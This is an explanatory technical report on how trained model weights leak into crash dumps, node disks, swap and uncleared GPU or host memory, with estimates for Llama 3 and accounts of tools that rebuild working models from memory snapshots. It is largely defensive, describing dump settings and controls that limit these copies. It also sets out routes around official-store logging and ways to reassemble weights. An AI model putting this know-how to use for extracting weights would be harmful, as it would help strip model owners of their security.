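# Incidental copies of model weights in crash dumps, local disks and uncleared memory

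## How weights end up outside their intended storage

An incidental copy of model weights is a full or partial copy of a trained AI model that a computer makes as a side effect of running or debugging the model, outside the storage its owner set aside for it. Such a copy can end up in a crash dump, on a server's local disk, in a saved image of a program's memory, or in a memory chip that nobody cleared after a job ended. Most of the mechanisms are decades old and well known in computer security, but with AI models the leftover data can include a company's most valuable file.

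The weights, also known as parameters, are the numbers that a model learns in training. A large language model has billions of them, and running it consists mostly of multiplying its input by them. According to a study by the research organisation RAND (2024) of how AI companies could protect their weights, a thief who had the weights would need only the model's architecture, meaning the arrangement of layers into which the numbers fit, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND regards the architecture as harder to keep secret than the weights because it is small, many employees have to know it, and a thief might work it out from the structure of the weights.

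### Where the numbers are supposed to be

Organisations keep weights in checkpoints, which are deliberately saved copies of the training state from which a run can resume after a failure. Engineers also call the finished files that a serving system loads checkpoints. Checkpoints normally sit in central storage that many servers reach over a network. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta used 240 petabytes of storage spread over 7,500 servers for Llama 3, a family of models whose largest member has 405 billion parameters. Here, "official store" means storage of this kind, with its access rules and logs.

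The computing happens on other machines, called nodes. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) defines a node as one server in a cluster, a physical host with GPUs inside it. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that carries out very many simple calculations at once. Each of Meta's training nodes had eight GPUs and two ordinary processors. The ordinary processors work with host memory, the server's normal RAM, which the operating system manages. Each GPU board also has its own memory, 80 GB on the boards Meta used. This GPU main memory, which programmers call global memory, holds the weights during a job.

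A GPU kernel is a program that runs on the GPU, such as a single matrix multiplication, and is unrelated to an operating system kernel. NVIDIA's *CUDA C++ Programming Guide* describes it as a function that many threads execute in parallel. Groups of these threads share a small, fast memory on the chip called workgroup local memory. OpenCL, an open standard for GPU programming, calls it local memory, while NVIDIA's CUDA calls it shared memory and uses "local memory" for something else.

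*CUDA-Programming Model* (2020), a personal copy of an NVIDIA guide, gives the lifetimes of data in two types of GPU memory. Data in shared memory lasts as long as the group of threads that uses it, and data in global memory persists from one kernel to the next within the same application. These rules cover how long a programmer may rely on the data, but they don't guarantee that it is erased afterwards. Residual data, the contents that remain after a program releases the space, exists because that guarantee is missing.

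### From the official store to the chip

When a company serves a model from a newly started node, the node may first copy the checkpoint from the official store, which holds the intended copy, to its own disk, since reading the files over the network every time is slow. The company wants this staging file while the model is loading, or perhaps until the job ends. If the file is still on the disk weeks later, when the node is doing other work, it no longer has a use. The file may also contain the whole model even if the node computes with only part of it. vLLM's *Debugging Tips*, the documentation of a widely used open-source program for serving language models, explains that when several GPUs share a model, every process reads the whole model and then splits it, unless someone has already converted the checkpoint into pieces.

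The weights pass from the disk into host memory. The intended copy there is a buffer that exists while the data moves on to the GPU, but Linux also caches recently read files in spare host memory in case they are read again. *Breaking the Ice* (Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang, 2026) reports start-up times for vLLM measured with the checkpoint files already in this cache. vLLM read them from RAM and loaded a model of 16 billion parameters in nearly five seconds. The cached files can stay in memory after the program that read them exits. If host memory runs short, the operating system may also move part of a program's memory to an area of the disk called swap. Any weights moved there form a second copy on the disk, without a file name that identifies them as part of a model.

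The working copy is then loaded into GPU main memory, where it can stay for as long as the service runs. Incidental copies arise from it in several ways. If a kernel fails, the GPU driver can write a core dump, a file with the failed program's memory and state for engineers to examine. By default the dump contains the entire GPU context, which for a large model means hundreds of gigabytes, according to *CUDA Core Dump* by the vLLM developer You (2025). He calls a dump of that size impractical, recommends settings that leave out the memory contents, and advises against enabling the feature in production at all. Full GPU dumps should be rare, since a developer has to switch the feature on. They may be less rare than before, however, as *Tracing Hanging and Complicated GPU Kernels Down To The Source Code*, You's follow-up some months later, reports that adoption of the technique has grown.

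Engineers and serving systems also deliberately save copies of a running program's memory, called snapshots, to debug the program or to resume it later without repeating its start-up. The weights are copied incidentally because they are in that memory. When a job ends, the GPU's memory becomes available to other jobs, and the old contents are still there unless something has overwritten them first, which engineers call scrubbing.

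In the last step, a kernel copies a small block of a weight matrix into workgroup local memory, multiplies with it, and brings in the next block. Only fragments of the model are on the chip at any moment, but the next kernel could be able to read whatever the last one left. LeftoverLocals, a leak disclosed in January 2024, exposed this type of memory. RAND says only that the exposed memory "might include model weights".

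### How much of a model a copy holds

A large model does not fit on one GPU, so engineers split it into shards, one for each GPU. For an even split, the size of the weights in one shard is

$$\text{shard size} = \frac{\text{parameters} \times \text{bytes per parameter}}{\text{number of shards}}$$

The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 GB at 2 bytes each. A node with eight 80 GB GPUs has only 640 GB of GPU memory, so the model needs two nodes. Splitting it evenly across their 16 GPUs puts a shard of about 51 GB on each. A complete memory dump from one GPU would therefore hold about 6% of the model, and dumps from all eight GPUs in a node would hold half. The rest of each GPU's memory is available for working data, which this calculation leaves out.

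Both numbers in the formula besides the parameter count depend on how the operator runs the model. CoreWeave's *selecting an instance*, a cloud provider's guide to choosing servers, describes 16-bit numbers as the standard for training and lists 8-bit and 4-bit formats for serving. At 8 bits the same model shrinks to 405 GB and fits on a single node, so one node's GPU memory now contains all of it. Training goes the other way. Meta cut each working copy of the model into 128 pieces, which makes a little over 6 GB of weights per GPU during computation, less than 1% of the model. Since the eight closest pieces usually share a server, a training node held roughly what a single GPU holds in the serving example. (These figures are arithmetic from the configuration that Meta published, and they ignore small differences between the pieces.)

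Incidental copies therefore vary widely in how much of the model they contain. A failed training process leaves a small part of the weights in its dump, while a staging file on a serving node may contain the entire model. How much host memory can hold depends on its size. Of the four test machines that Kabakibo and colleagues describe, two had 2 TB of host memory, enough to cache all 810 GB of weights, and two had 251 GB.

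### Why the copies recur

Weights are loaded into memory often. *InstantInfer* (2026), a paper on faster loading, lists the usual reasons: a provider with many models loads each one on demand, a burst of requests calls for more instances, a developer changes the weights or the configuration, or a failure forces a restart. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, more than eight a day. Each restart is another opportunity for an incidental copy to be left behind, though it may not leave one.

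Designers of serving systems also have a reason to keep weights close to the GPU, because users wait while a model loads. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026) describes one system that preloads models into host memory when it predicts demand for them, and another that loads predicted models onto idle GPUs. The survey *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) reports that a third system, FlashServe, stages snapshots in host memory and cuts start-up time by a factor of up to 49 compared with loading from Amazon's S3 storage service. *Tangram* (2025) goes furthest, proposing to leave parameters in GPU memory after the system has released the model, in case the next request is for the same one. Residual data, which a security team would normally treat as a problem, is an intended part of that design.

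It is unclear how strong this incentive will remain. In the prototype that *Tangram* examines, loading the parameters was still the largest part of the cold-start delay. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* puts weight loading at only 5–11% of a cold start and finds that compilation is the longest stage of a current vLLM start. If that figure holds widely, extra copies of the weights speed up starts much less than their designers hoped.

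### The routes and the people or programs at the end of them

| Route | What triggers it | Possible reader | What ends the copy's life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core dump | A program crashes on a node with dumps switched on | Anyone with access to the directory or storage that collects dumps | Deletion of the file and of every forwarded copy |
| Memory snapshot | An engineer or a serving system saves a running program | Anyone with access to the place that holds snapshots | Deletion of the snapshot and its backups |
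| Staging file | A loader copies the checkpoint to the node's disk | Another program with permission to read the disk; whoever obtains the drive | Deletion, followed by overwriting or sanitization of the drive |
| Swap | Host memory runs short | An administrator or intruder with full control of the node; whoever obtains the drive | Overwriting by later swap data, or sanitization |
| Residual GPU memory | A job or kernel finishes and nothing scrubs the memory | The next program on that GPU, or one that shares it | Scrubbing, overwriting by later work, or loss of power |
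| Residual host memory | A program exits, or its files stay in the cache | Software with full control of the node; a later program, if the system does not clear memory first | Scrubbing, reuse of the space, or loss of power |

Sanitization means making data on a storage device infeasible to recover, and for a drive it takes more than deleting the file.

The readers in the table differ in what they need. A program that shares the machine, or runs on it next, may belong to a legitimate customer of the same cloud. It doesn't need a password to the official store, but it does need a flaw or memory that wasn't cleared, and it gets only what remains in the memory it can reach. RAND describes such a case, LeftoverLocals, in which a malicious process on a machine extracts private GPU memory.

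Anyone with access to debugging storage can reach the weights in it without exploiting a technical flaw. This includes people such as an engineer on another team, a supplier who helps to diagnose crashes, or an intruder with a stolen employee account. Following You's debugging advice widens this group. Many jobs run in containers, temporary environments that are deleted along with their files when the job fails, so he suggests directing the dump to persistent storage. This is sensible for debugging, but it means the copy of the weights is no longer deleted with the container. RAND's closest precedent is Uber, where attackers found backups of user databases in a less secure environment outside production.

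Someone could obtain the hardware by stealing a server or buying a discarded drive. Disks matter most because they keep their contents without power, while ordinary memory soon loses them. RAND cites several companies that failed to destroy data on drives they threw away, and the theft of a laptop holding records on 17.5 million US veterans and service members. Neither those cases nor Uber's involved model weights. They show that organisations lose track of secondary copies of sensitive data. Extending this to weights is an inference, though a fairly small one.

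All these readers avoid the controls on the official store. The store can require strong authentication and log every request, but a serving job passes those checks once, when it loads the model. The log then contains one authorised read by one service account, and it will not record somebody opening a core dump or pulling a drive out of the node a month later. Encrypting the official files does not necessarily protect these copies, since the job normally has to decrypt the weights before it can compute with them. RAND therefore lists additional, less secure copies among the ways of bypassing the primary security system altogether. It notes that some of them may be accidental leftovers that no one knows about, and advises companies to centralise all copies on a few monitored systems.

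RAND expects the size of frontier weights to make theft easier to notice. This protection also applies to incidental copies, because sending 810 GB out of a data centre over the network creates the same amount of traffic whether it comes from the official store or a forgotten staging file. It helps only if somebody also monitors outgoing traffic from the nodes and the debugging storage, and it does not help if a drive leaves the building.

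## Core dumps from a failed GPU job

A GPU job fails with an "illegal memory access" when one of its threads reads or writes an address outside the memory the program has reserved. The cause is often an ordinary bug. Kaichao You describes one in vLLM, where a kernel that handles position information worked only if two of the model's dimensions were equal. They differed in GLM-4.5V, a new model at the time, so the kernel accessed memory outside its allocation. Bugs like this tend to appear when engineers try a new model or kernel, so the weights in memory at that moment may well be the company's newest.

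The error message in that case wrongly pointed to the code that exchanges data between GPUs. This is normal because the CPU launches GPU kernels without waiting for them to finish. A fault is therefore reported only at some later call, and You considers the resulting error traces "basically always incorrect". To find the faulty kernel, an engineer needs a CUDA core dump, a record of the GPU at the moment of the fault that only the GPU driver can make.

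### From the fault to the file

With core dumps switched on, a fault sets off these steps:

1. The GPU hardware raises an exception and passes it to the driver.
2. The driver collects the state of each processor on the GPU, including the kernel it was running and the instruction it had reached.
3. The driver writes this state to a file, together with the contents of GPU main memory. The program can appear frozen until the file is complete.
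4. The driver aborts the program on the CPU, and the operating system may then write a second dump, this time of host memory.

Core dumps are off by default, according to NVIDIA's manual for its GPU debugger. With them off, the driver only marks the program's CUDA context as unusable. A context is roughly the GPU's counterpart of a running program and includes its code, memory and state on that GPU.

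When GPU core dumps are enabled, the driver by default saves every memory region it can access, according to NVIDIA's *Coredump Attributes Control API*, the reference for controlling dumps from within a program. You's estimate of hundreds of gigabytes is more consistent with a dump of a whole node than of a single 80 GB GPU.

In his debugging guide, You recommends keeping the feature out of production because the extra error checks slow the kernels down. He does not base this advice on confidentiality. That is natural in a debugging guide, but a team could follow it carefully and make all its decisions about dumps without anyone thinking about the weights.

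By default, the driver writes the file to the program's working directory and does not print its path. An engineer who turns dumps on for one test and forgets about them could therefore leave behind files that nobody on the team has seen. Searching for them by name is also unreliable, because NVIDIA's debugger manual gives a default name that ends in `.nvcudmp`, while its programming reference gives one that begins with `core.cuda`. An operator can also choose a different name or have the driver send the dump directly to another program, such as a compressor.

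The file name that You recommends contains the host, the process number and the time, so every crash creates a new file instead of overwriting an older one. If the directory is on persistent storage, the files accumulate until someone deletes them. Anyone who obtains one can examine it on a computer without a GPU, as NVIDIA notes.

Core dumps are harder to produce on some machines. NVIDIA supports them only with a special developer setting when a GPU is in confidential-computing mode, which is meant to keep even the machine's operator from reading a job's data. On virtual GPUs, which let several virtual machines share a board, someone has to enable debugging first. Sharing can also lead to more dumps. Under MPS, an NVIDIA service that lets several programs share a GPU, a fault in one program makes all the others fail too, and each program with core dumps enabled writes its own.

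### Leaving the memory out

An engineer can find the faulty instruction without the weights. NVIDIA provides flags that each leave out one part of the data, and You recommends using all five of the following.

| Flag | What the driver leaves out | Effect on weights in the dump |
|---|---|---|
| `skip_global_memory` | GPU main memory | Removes the model, or the shard on that GPU |
| `skip_shared_memory` | Workgroup local memory | Removes the small blocks in use when the fault occurred |
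| `skip_local_memory` | Private working memory of each thread | Removes a few intermediate values at most |
| `skip_constbank_memory` | Constant memory, which holds items such as a kernel's parameters | Little or none |
| `skip_nonrelocated_elf_images` | Extra copies of the compiled GPU code | None |

The remaining dump is small but still shows where the fault occurred. In You's test, the debugger could identify the kernel, the thread and the address of the instruction that caused the exception. It could also find the line of source code if the developers had compiled the program with line information. The dump no longer contains the data the kernel was processing, which would matter for a bug that only certain data trigger. For complicated cases, You suggests isolating the kernel and reproducing the fault in a minimal example, which usually doesn't need the real weights.

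It is not clear whether the flags always work. NVIDIA's debugger manual describes `skip_global_memory` as leaving out the GPU's global memory. Its programming reference describes the same flag as leaving out global data "that does not belong to any context". Read literally, that would keep the weights in the dump, since they belong to the job's context. The practical evidence mostly favours the first description. In a test by You with all five flags set, the log showed that 0 bytes of global memory were written to the dump, although his test program held only 16 numbers of its own there.

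One user describes a contrary result in *Cuda core dump does not work properly when many device assert happens*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum. They set the same five flags on an H100, the type of GPU Meta used for Llama 3, and found 60,664,320,160 bytes of global memory listed as written in the log. That is about 61 GB, or three quarters of the memory on an 80 GB board. Nobody in the thread explains or confirms the result, and other users there describe behaviour that changes with the driver version. It could be a fault in one old driver or a misleading log line. One unexplained report doesn't establish that the flags are unreliable, but it justifies checking the file size after a test crash, which takes a minute.

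One newer setting avoids the problem by making the driver log the details of the exception without writing a dump file. Another restricts the dump to contexts that have faulted. NVIDIA now also lets a program register functions that the driver calls when a dump starts and finishes. NVIDIA doesn't say what they are for, but an operator could use them to report each new dump to a central log, so that dump files don't go unnoticed.

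A program can change these settings in its own code, but any values that a user or launch script passes through the environment before CUDA starts permanently override the program's values. Turning dumps off inside the program therefore doesn't rule them out, so whoever launches the jobs has to control the settings.

### Dumps from a job that hangs

Some failures never raise an exception. *Mycroft* (2025), a paper on tracing faults in large training jobs, describes "gray failures" in which training halts without an obvious alert, for example because one exchange of data between GPUs is stuck. The GPUs may then sit idle until somebody notices and restarts the job, which clears the hang but doesn't show the engineer what caused it.

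For these cases NVIDIA offers a dump on request. Somebody has to enable it before the program starts, and the driver then opens a pipe, an operating system channel, for each CUDA program. Writing to the pipe makes the driver save the GPU's state as it would after an exception. You's team and its collaborators used this method, together with a way of tracing the faulty source line, to find a hang in an attention kernel that vLLM uses to serve models. The flags that omit memory also apply here, and You sets them in his example.

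The driver can also interrupt a healthy job on request and save a dump that includes a working copy of the weights. The safeguard is the restriction on who can write to the pipe that requests the dump, which is normally the account the job runs under. This is a weak safeguard on a training cluster where many engineers share one account. It would make sense to enable the feature only for a job under investigation, rather than for every job as a precaution.

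Another option, which You mentions, is to have the GPU stop when an exception occurs and wait, with its memory intact, for an engineer to connect a debugger. This leaves no copy on disk, but the weights stay in GPU memory until the engineer responds.

### The second dump, from the operating system

After the driver has finished its own dump, it aborts the program on the CPU. Linux treats this like any other crash and can write a core dump of the program's host memory. You finds that this second file contains little useful information and is hard to analyse, so the engineers have no use for this copy. A flag can prevent the abort, but he advises against it because in his experiments the program could then keep running with corrupted data in memory. It is safer to accept the abort and limit the dump on the Linux side.

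Whether the file contains weights depends on what the program had in host memory when it crashed. Weights pass through host memory while a model loads, and any that the operator keeps off the GPU to save space stay there. A training job also copies weights back to host memory when it writes a checkpoint. A service that has finished loading may have no weights left in host memory, or only the remains of a buffer that it has not yet returned to the operating system. According to *core(5)*, the Linux manual page on core dumps, Linux never dumps memory-mapped device pages such as a graphics card's frame buffer. GPU main memory should therefore appear only in the driver's dump.

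Whether a dump contains the weights also depends on how the program loaded them. The Linux setting `coredump_filter` determines which types of memory go into the dump. By default it includes anonymous memory, which a program requests for its own use, and excludes memory that mirrors a file on disk. If a loader reads a checkpoint into its own buffer, the weights will be in the dump. If it maps the file into memory and works from there, Linux leaves them out. Two programs serving the same model can therefore leave very different dumps, even if neither developer considered this when choosing how to load the weights.

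A developer can exclude a region of memory from core dumps by marking it with the `MADV_DONTDUMP` flag. This is the neatest of the available controls because the dump still contains everything an engineer would want for debugging the rest of the program. But the loader has to set the flag on each buffer that holds weights, and a buffer someone adds later won't have it by default.

The `core_pattern` setting determines where the dump goes. It contains either a file name template or the name of a program that receives the dump. An administrator can also limit the size of dumps, where a limit of zero means no dump. Linux enforces the limit when it writes the dump to a file but ignores it when it passes the dump to a program, so the receiving program determines how much to keep.

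On many distributions the receiving program is systemd-coredump, part of the software that manages a Linux system's services. Arch Linux's *COREDUMP.CONF(5)* documents its defaults:

- It compresses each dump and stores it in a fixed directory on the node.
- It caps a saved dump at 32 GB, roughly the weights of a 16-billion-parameter model at 2 bytes each.
- It deletes old dumps once they take up more than 10% of the disk, and tries to keep 15% of the disk free. A separate clean-up service removes dumps by age.
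- It saves dumps from programs in containers on the host, outside the container.

A GPU dump in a container's working directory disappears with the container, so You recommends putting it somewhere else. A dump of the same job's host memory survives because Linux runs the program that receives it outside the container. Checking the container's files is therefore not enough to show that the job left no dump behind.

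Even with storage turned off, systemd-coredump still has to write the dump to disk to process it, and removes it only afterwards, according to Arch Linux. The contents might then remain on the drive until something overwrites them. To avoid this, an administrator also has to set the maximum size for processing to zero.

All of these limits apply only to the operating system's dump. The GPU dump is more likely to contain a large part of the model, but Linux doesn't limit its size or age by default. The NVIDIA driver itself writes the GPU dump to the location given in the job's settings, so the 32 GB cap and the automatic clean-up don't apply.

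Linux can also save the host memory of a whole machine when the operating system crashes. A mechanism called kdump keeps a small spare copy of the operating system in reserve, which starts after the crash and writes the contents of memory to a file. Without a filter, this file would include every program's memory and the cached checkpoint files, which a single program's dump leaves out. On a server with enough host memory, it could contain a whole model. Administrators normally filter out programs' data, cached files and free memory to keep the file manageable, which also removes most of the weights. Such crashes occur in AI clusters. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), which describes training at Meta, calls Linux generally reliable but reports occasional faults and lockups in the operating system.

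### Who can read a dump

By default, only root can access dumps from systemd-coredump. In May 2025 the security company Qualys (2025) disclosed two flaws that broke this kind of restriction. CVE-2025-4598 was in systemd-coredump, the default on Fedora and Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 and 10. CVE-2025-5054 was in Apport, Ubuntu's crash reporter, and affected every Ubuntu release since 16.04.

Both flaws depend on timing. When a program crashes, the crash handler must determine which program it was and who may see its memory. The affected handlers identified the program by its process number, which Linux can reuse. In the Apport case, an attacker with an ordinary account could make a privileged program crash and quickly start another process with the same number inside a container. Apport then treated the crash as one from inside the container and forwarded the dump there, exposing the privileged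 program's memory. Qualys used the flaws to obtain hashed passwords from a crashed program that checks users' logins.

Qualys warned that attackers could extract passwords, encryption keys or customer data. Galland (2025), writing for Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, was much less alarmed in *Apport local information disclosure vulnerability fixes available*. He put the severity at 4.7 out of 10 and pointed out that the flaws expose only the memory of SUID programs, which run with their owner's privileges regardless of who starts them. A training or serving job has no reason to be a SUID program, so these flaws would not have exposed the model weights in its dump.

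They are still limited evidence about how dumps are protected. The protection is a decision that a crash handler makes just after a program fails, whether inside or outside a container, and two widely used handlers got that decision wrong. Van der Waa (2025), on a security mailing list, quotes Qualys's description of a two-part fix. The handler must always check the flag that Linux uses to mark programs whose memory ordinary users may not see, and Linux must give the handler a reference to the crashed program itself instead of a number that another program can take over. *core(5)* lists this reference as available from Linux 6.16, so servers with older versions need it as a separate patch.

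In an AI cluster, someone is more likely to read a dump through ordinary permissions than by exploiting a flaw. A crash handler can let ordinary users read the dumps of their own unprivileged programs, and on a cluster the "user" may be a service account that a whole team shares. GPU dumps don't pass through the handler. They go to a directory that the job's owner chose, and if that is a shared debugging folder, many people could have permission to read them.

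### What crashes could have left of Llama 3

Meta's account of training Llama 3 contains enough detail to estimate how much of a model crash dumps could hold over a full run. The run is no longer recent, but few companies have published comparable figures. Meta used up to 16,384 GPUs, divided each working copy of the model into 16 stages, and ran 128 copies in parallel. With each stage on one node, a full dump of one node's GPU memory would contain 1/16 of the weights.

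Of the 466 interruptions in 54 days, 419 were unexpected, which *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) works out as one every three hours. Suppose that every one of them produced a full dump of the affected node, and that failures were equally likely to strike any of the 16 positions. The first dump always provides a new piece of the model. Later ones increasingly repeat pieces that earlier dumps already contain. The average number of dumps needed for a full set is

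$$16\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{16}\right) \approx 54$$

At Meta's rate of nearly eight failures a day, this would take about a week. The pieces would come from different training steps, and so from different versions of the model, since training changes the weights at every step. That could make it harder to turn the dumps into a working model, though it should matter less late in training, when the changes are small.

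Failed GPU jobs don't normally write a full core dump. Core dumps are off by default, and a team that turns them on has good reason to leave the memory out. Even with dumps turned on, most failures would not trigger one. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*, hardware caused 78% of the Llama 3 interruptions, and You explains that hardware errors don't produce a CUDA core dump because the driver can't attribute them to a particular thread.

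*From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reproduces a breakdown of failures at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, from clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs. Memory errors that the hardware detects make up 38.9% of the failures. The category closest to illegal memory accesses, "GPU execution errors", makes up 7.7%. It also includes hangs, which produce a dump only on request, and out-of-memory errors, which typically don't trigger one. If GPU execution errors had the same share in Meta's run, about 32 of the 419 failures could have produced a dump.

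The assumption that a whole node writes a dump is also generous. Training jobs usually run a separate process for each GPU, and a fault in one process would dump that GPU's memory, which held 1/128 of the model. The other processes on the node might then fail and write dumps too. You notes that GPUs often map each other's memory, so when one program exits, the others can make illegal memory accesses. A failure probably dumps the memory of between one and eight GPUs.

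If there are *k* equally likely pieces and *n* dumps, the average share of the model that the dumps cover is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)^n$$

This gives the following results for the 54 days:

| Failures that write a full dump | Dump covers the whole node (*k* = 16) | Dump covers one GPU (*k* = 128) |
|---|---|---|
| All 419 | 100% of the weights | 96% |
| 7.7% of them, about 32 | 87% | 22% |

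The table still assumes that someone switched on full dumps for the entire run and kept every file, so its figures are upper estimates for a careless operator, not a guess at what happened at Meta. It also assumes that failures are spread evenly, but they can cluster. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* traces 37 interruptions caused by numerical problems in a later Meta job to seven hosts. If the same host keeps failing in the same position, its dumps keep containing the same piece of the weights, and a full set takes longer to accumulate.

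Meta's later job, on about 32,000 GPUs, had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, compared with about 3.8 for Llama 3. Servers seem to have become more reliable, but the job was twice as large and would still have failed about nine times a day (assuming eight GPUs per server). For a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, *From Detection to Recovery* cites an estimate of one failure every 30 minutes. The Llama 3 rate implies the same frequency, while Meta's newer rate implies one failure every 50 minutes. *Mycroft* lists figures from other companies, ranging from at least one failure a day at ByteDance to one every 45 minutes at Microsoft. Bigger clusters create more opportunities for dumps, but each dump may hold less if operators split the model into more pieces.

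How long a dump survives partly depends on what happens to the node after the crash. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from failures without replacing hardware, reports that restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures across 19 large ByteDance jobs. A separate study of 256 GPUs reports that restarting the training processes could resolve 73% of failures. After such a restart, the node immediately resumes work with any dump still on its disk, and nobody has a pressing reason to look for it. If the node needs repair, the dump may leave the cluster with the drive.

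A crash on a serving node is worse. With 8-bit weights, the largest Llama 3 model fits on a single node, so one crash in which all eight GPUs write full dumps would leave a complete set of weights. The pieces would all come from the same finished model and would be available at once instead of accumulating over a week.

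## Recovering a working model from a memory snapshot

GPU dumps from a serving node may contain every weight of a model and still not be runnable on their own. In GPU memory the weights are long runs of numbers, and nothing marks where one layer ends and the next begins. The program keeps that information in host memory, as a description of each layer and the address of its weights on the GPU. Running the model requires matching these descriptions and addresses to the numbers in the GPU dumps.

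Two studies led by researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology show that software can recover a working model from a memory snapshot. Both studies address forensic investigators, who might need to examine the model in a self-driving car after a crash. The car's model may have kept learning since the manufacturer installed it, so a stored copy would no longer match. The investigators are in much the same position as a thief with a memory snapshot, since neither can count on the developer's help.

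### Putting the numbers back into layers

Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues (2024), in *AI Psychiatry*, describe a tool that needs two files: an image of the machine's entire host memory and a dump of the GPU memory. They made the second file with the on-request core dump that NVIDIA provides for debugging. It is therefore the same kind of file that an engineer investigating a hung job might leave in a shared folder. The tool then works through these steps:

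1. It finds the Python program in the host memory image, and within it the garbage collector, which keeps track of the program's objects so that Python can delete unused ones.
2. It goes through those objects until one has the features of a neural network, and follows the pointers from there to each layer. This gives the names, types and shapes of the layers.
3. For each layer, it looks for the matching tensor. A tensor is an array of numbers, such as a layer's weight matrix, and the program keeps a small record of each one in host memory.
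4. It throws out records that are damaged or that belong to tensors the program has already released. If a remaining record points to the GPU, the tool reads the numbers at that address in the GPU dump.
5. It creates an empty model with the same layers in a new program and fills in the numbers.

In one example, the first layer of a small image model has the shape 3 × 3 × 3 × 32, or 864 weights. The search produced three candidates. Two didn't point to valid GPU memory, and the remaining one was correct.

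The researchers tested five types of model in three versions of TensorFlow (2.2, 2.3 and 2.4) and three of PyTorch (1.6, 1.10 and 1.11), for a total of 30 models. TensorFlow and PyTorch are software libraries for building neural networks. The training data came from LISA (traffic sign images), CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and IMDB (film reviews). The tool recovered all the layers and weights of all 30 models, and each recovered model scored the same on test data as the original. The paper's "100% accuracy" refers to this recovery. The models classified between 64.1% and 98.5% of the test data correctly.

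Recovery took between 74 seconds and almost six hours. Every PyTorch model took less than 11 minutes because PyTorch links a model directly to its tensors. With TensorFlow, the tool had to sort through as many as 849 invalid candidates for one model.

The largest of these models had 94.6 million weights, so the largest Llama 3 model is more than 4,000 times its size. That gap may matter less than it seems, because recovery time depended little on the number of weights. In TensorFlow 2.3, a model with 2.8 million weights took slightly longer than the one with 94.6 million. The work is in finding the tensors, and large language models have relatively few, very large ones. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 has 291 tensors, while the tool followed 940 GPU pointers to recover the largest TensorFlow model.

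The researchers also took ten snapshots of each of two models during training, at five-minute intervals. Every recovered copy performed like the original at the time of the snapshot. A snapshot taken during training can therefore be usable, at least when the whole model is on one machine.

Oygenblik and colleagues tested their own method on machines they controlled. Their code is public, but they did not release the original memory dumps, citing the dumps' size and restrictions on the test systems. They provide sample dumps for two models instead, so others can check the method but not the full set of results.

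### Recovering the code as well

Weights and a list of layers are enough if the framework already contains the code for every type of layer. Many developers write some of their own, and then the recovered numbers have nothing to run them. In February 2026, Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues, in *Achieving Zen*, presented a second tool, Zen, for this problem. They define a deployed model as

$$M = (MR, PR, \phi, E)$$

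The mathematical representation, *MR*, consists of the weights, the layer types and the connections between layers. The programmatic representation, *PR*, is the code that implements the layers, and *φ* links each layer to its code. The execution context, *E*, consists of the hardware, the software libraries and the state of the running program.

Zen uses existing techniques such as AI Psychiatry for *MR* and adds *PR* and *φ*. Python compiles source code into bytecode, an intermediate form that stays in memory while the program runs. Zen collects this bytecode and keeps the parts that the model's layers use. In a drone example, the memory image contained 59,054 functions, of which 342 belonged to the model.

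A memory image may lack external libraries and settings, so Zen doesn't recover *E*. Instead, it compares the model with a collection of known open models and selects the most similar one. An investigator then sets up that model's normal software environment, and Zen patches in the code that differs.

The test set had seven well-known base models and 14 customised versions of them, covering image recognition and language. Zen identified the right base model every time, and all 21 recovered models performed the same or nearly the same as before. Exporting only the weights and structure to ONNX, a common file format for models, would have worked for eight of the 21 and failed for the other 13, all of which had custom code.

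The largest model tested was Llama 3 8B, so this approach has reached the size of a small modern language model. But the evidence is weaker for Llama than for the image models. Meta has not released the training data, so the researchers gave the Llama models 100 text samples and judged by hand whether the output was reasonable. This would reveal a badly broken copy but could miss small errors. The paper also describes collecting only an image of host memory, so it is unclear whether the Llama weights came from a GPU.

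Zen requires a Python program, a common framework, an uncorrupted memory image, memory without hardware encryption, and a close relative of the model in its library. If a frontier developer uses its own architecture and serving software, the library might not contain such a relative, and a thief would then have to rebuild the environment by hand. Relying on that protection would be unwise, because the custom code is still in the memory image and RAND already considers architectures hard to keep secret. Smaller companies have even less protection, since about 89% of participants in an earlier study cited by Oygenblik and colleagues relied heavily on open-source code.

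### Incomplete copies

Both tools start with a complete image of one machine running an intact model, and *AI Psychiatry* states that its method relies on a complete dump. Neither study tests a partial dump, memory that a program has already released, or a large model split across many nodes, which are the situations that matter most for incidental copies of frontier models.

Oygenblik and colleagues regard it as impossible to tell where tensors start and end in a GPU dump without the matching host memory. That is plausible for an unknown model, but a thief who knows the architecture already has a list of the layers and their shapes and should find the problem much easier. Anyone else would have to obtain the architecture first. For a language model, they would also need the tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers that the model takes as input.

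The missing information may be in the operating system's dump from the same crash, which could contain the Python objects that describe the layers. A team that keeps both files in one folder may therefore be storing the weights with the information needed to assemble them. Engineers have little use for the operating system's dump, so they lose very little by deleting it.

AI Psychiatry discards any tensor that the program no longer uses, even if its numbers are still intact. This is right for an investigator, who wants the live model and not an older version. But the 30 successes therefore don't show how much of a model someone could recover after the job has ended and released its memory, when other programs may have overwritten the descriptions, the numbers or both.

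To rebuild a sharded model, a thief would have to recover every shard and join them, which requires knowing how the operator split the model. Some operators give each GPU a run of consecutive layers, while others cut every weight matrix into strips and give each GPU one strip. Either way, the model can't run properly with a shard missing, and nobody can calculate the missing weights from the others. A thief with seven of eight equal shards of the largest Llama 3 model would lack about 51 billion weights.

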